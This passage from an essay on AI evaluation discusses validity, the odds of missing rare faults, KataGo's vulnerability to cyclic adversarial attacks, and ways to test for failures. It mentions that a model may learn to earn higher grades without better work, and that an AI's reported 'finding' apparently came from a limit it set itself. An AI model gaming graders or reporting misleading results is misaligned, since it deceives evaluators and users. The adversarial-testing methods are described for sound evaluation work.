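The *Standards* are compatible with this. They treat validity as a property of an interpretation rather than of the test, and call for evidence about how test takers reach their answers when the interpretation depends on it. Their mathematics example contrasts reasoning with a narrow routine, which is a difference in generality. On that criterion, the pupil who simplifies fractions by repeated subtraction passes because the method is general, while the one who strikes out matching digits fails, however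 human that trick may be.

A score can be valid even if the model's method isn't human-like. But if testers use a human exam as a shortcut, and assume that a model which passes can do everything that a person who passed could do, the score is valid only if abilities that go together in people also go together in the model.

### The chance of missing a rare fault

A test made of typical items is a poor way to find a rare fault. If a fault affects a share $q$ of all natural items, and a tester draws $n$ of them independently at random, the chance that none of them reveals it is

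$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - q)^n$$

If a fault affects one item in 1,000, a test of 1,000 items has a probability of $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ of missing it completely. Reducing that probability to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 items. If the fault affects one item in 10,000, a test of 1,000 items will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 items.

These figures are optimistic because they assume independent items. Suppose the 1,000 items are 100 puzzles, each worded ten ways, and that the fault depends on the puzzle. The tester then has only 100 chances to find the fault, and the probability of missing it rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

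A benchmark can also trigger the fault without anyone recognising it. The fault would typically cause only one or two wrong answers in 1,000. A system that scores 95 per cent gets about 50 wrong, and most of the others may be unrelated slips. To recognise the fault, somebody has to read the wrong answers and notice that one of them belongs to a class of failures.

Whether a fault this rare matters depends on the use. A service that answers a million questions a day would make the error about 1,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if each error does little harm and users can easily spot it. But if an opponent can choose the questions, how often the fault occurs in ordinary use hardly matters, as KataGo's average and worst-case results show.

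### Checks that follow from the Go results

The easiest precaution is to state the scope of a claim along with the score. The games strongly support the claim that KataGo with 4,096 visits wins nearly all its games against people who don't know how to attack rings, but not the much broader claim that it has mastered Go. For Epoch's work tests, a careful statement would give the tasks, the date, the models' settings and the fact that the requirements were those of one organisation. Readers could then judge how similar their own work is.

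The scope should also include how people will check the output. If a reliable check exists, a system with many unknown faults can still be very useful, because its failures only waste time. Lean provides such a check for formal proofs. A Go player has no comparable way to verify a program's move during a game, and a client who commissions a research plan may not discover its flaws for months. People need more evidence that a system will do well on new cases when its output is harder to check.

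Testers should search deliberately for failures that would have serious consequences, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. This can work for other systems if testers can try many inputs and score how close each one comes to causing a failure. They can then keep and alter the closest ones, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess positions.

The results of a search for exploits should be reported separately from a program's ordinary record, because combining the two would produce a number with no clear meaning. A search that finds nothing is informative only if readers know how much effort went into it, since some attacks on KataGo appeared only after hundreds of GPU-days without progress. A report should therefore give the computation used, the access to the system and the kinds of input allowed.

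Testers can also vary items in ways that should not affect the answer. Hu and colleagues rotated chess positions and found that language models often called the result illegal. Changes that should affect the answer are just as important, because a system that ignored the position entirely would pass every test of the first kind. Testers could move a ring in Go to another part of the board, then open a gap in it, and check whether the program's judgement stays the same after the first change and improves after the second.

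These variations lose their value if developers train on them. Repaired versions of KataGo beat the ring attacks they had practised against but lost to new ones. A good test would therefore hold back whole kinds of variation, not just some examples of each. An ordinary split into training and test questions would put corner rings in both sets and never test rings at the side of the board.

To support the broadest claims, testers also need evidence about how a system gets its results. Gathering it takes a lot of work and may not settle the matter. Researchers found channels in KataGo's network that respond to rings, but still don't know what the network computes wrongly. Simpler inspection can help too. Anyone who read GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment closely could see that the "finding" came from the limit Astra had set, which a table of scores would not have shown.

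### How far the comparison with Go reaches

Differences between language models and Go programs affect almost every part of this argument. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so nobody can dispute that the ring of stones was captured. But whether a language model's research plan or chart counts as good depends partly on the grader. A search for failures may find inputs where the system is right and the grader is wrong, and a system may learn to get higher grades without doing better work.

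A Go opponent also spends the whole game trying to reach the positions the program plays worst. Most people who ask a language model to summarise a report aren't trying to make it fail, so its average performance matters more to them than KataGo's does to someone relying on it against a prepared opponent. The comparison with Go is closer when a model screens claims for fraud or defends a computer network, because fraudsters and attackers benefit from its mistakes and can share what they learn.

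Some differences between Go matches and benchmarks strengthen the lesson of the cyclic attack. A match record measures winning, which is the goal of Go, whereas a benchmark usually stands in for work that looks quite different. KataGo also had only one game to learn and practiced it tens of millions of times. If a large gap in its skill still survived, gaps are at least as plausible in a system that people use for law, medicine and programming.

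Other differences between KataGo and language models weaken the comparison. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including explanations of common mistakes, whereas KataGo learned from games against itself. A language model's abilities may therefore be correlated more like a person's. It can also use outside tools, and a sentence of advice is sometimes enough to correct it, which is impossible with KataGo. The study of potemkins found gaps between models' ability to define a concept and their ability to use it, but without a human comparison group it can't show how unusual those gaps are. The cyclic attack proves that one system with a superhuman record had a blind spot that a novice could see, but it can't be used to estimate how many other systems have one.
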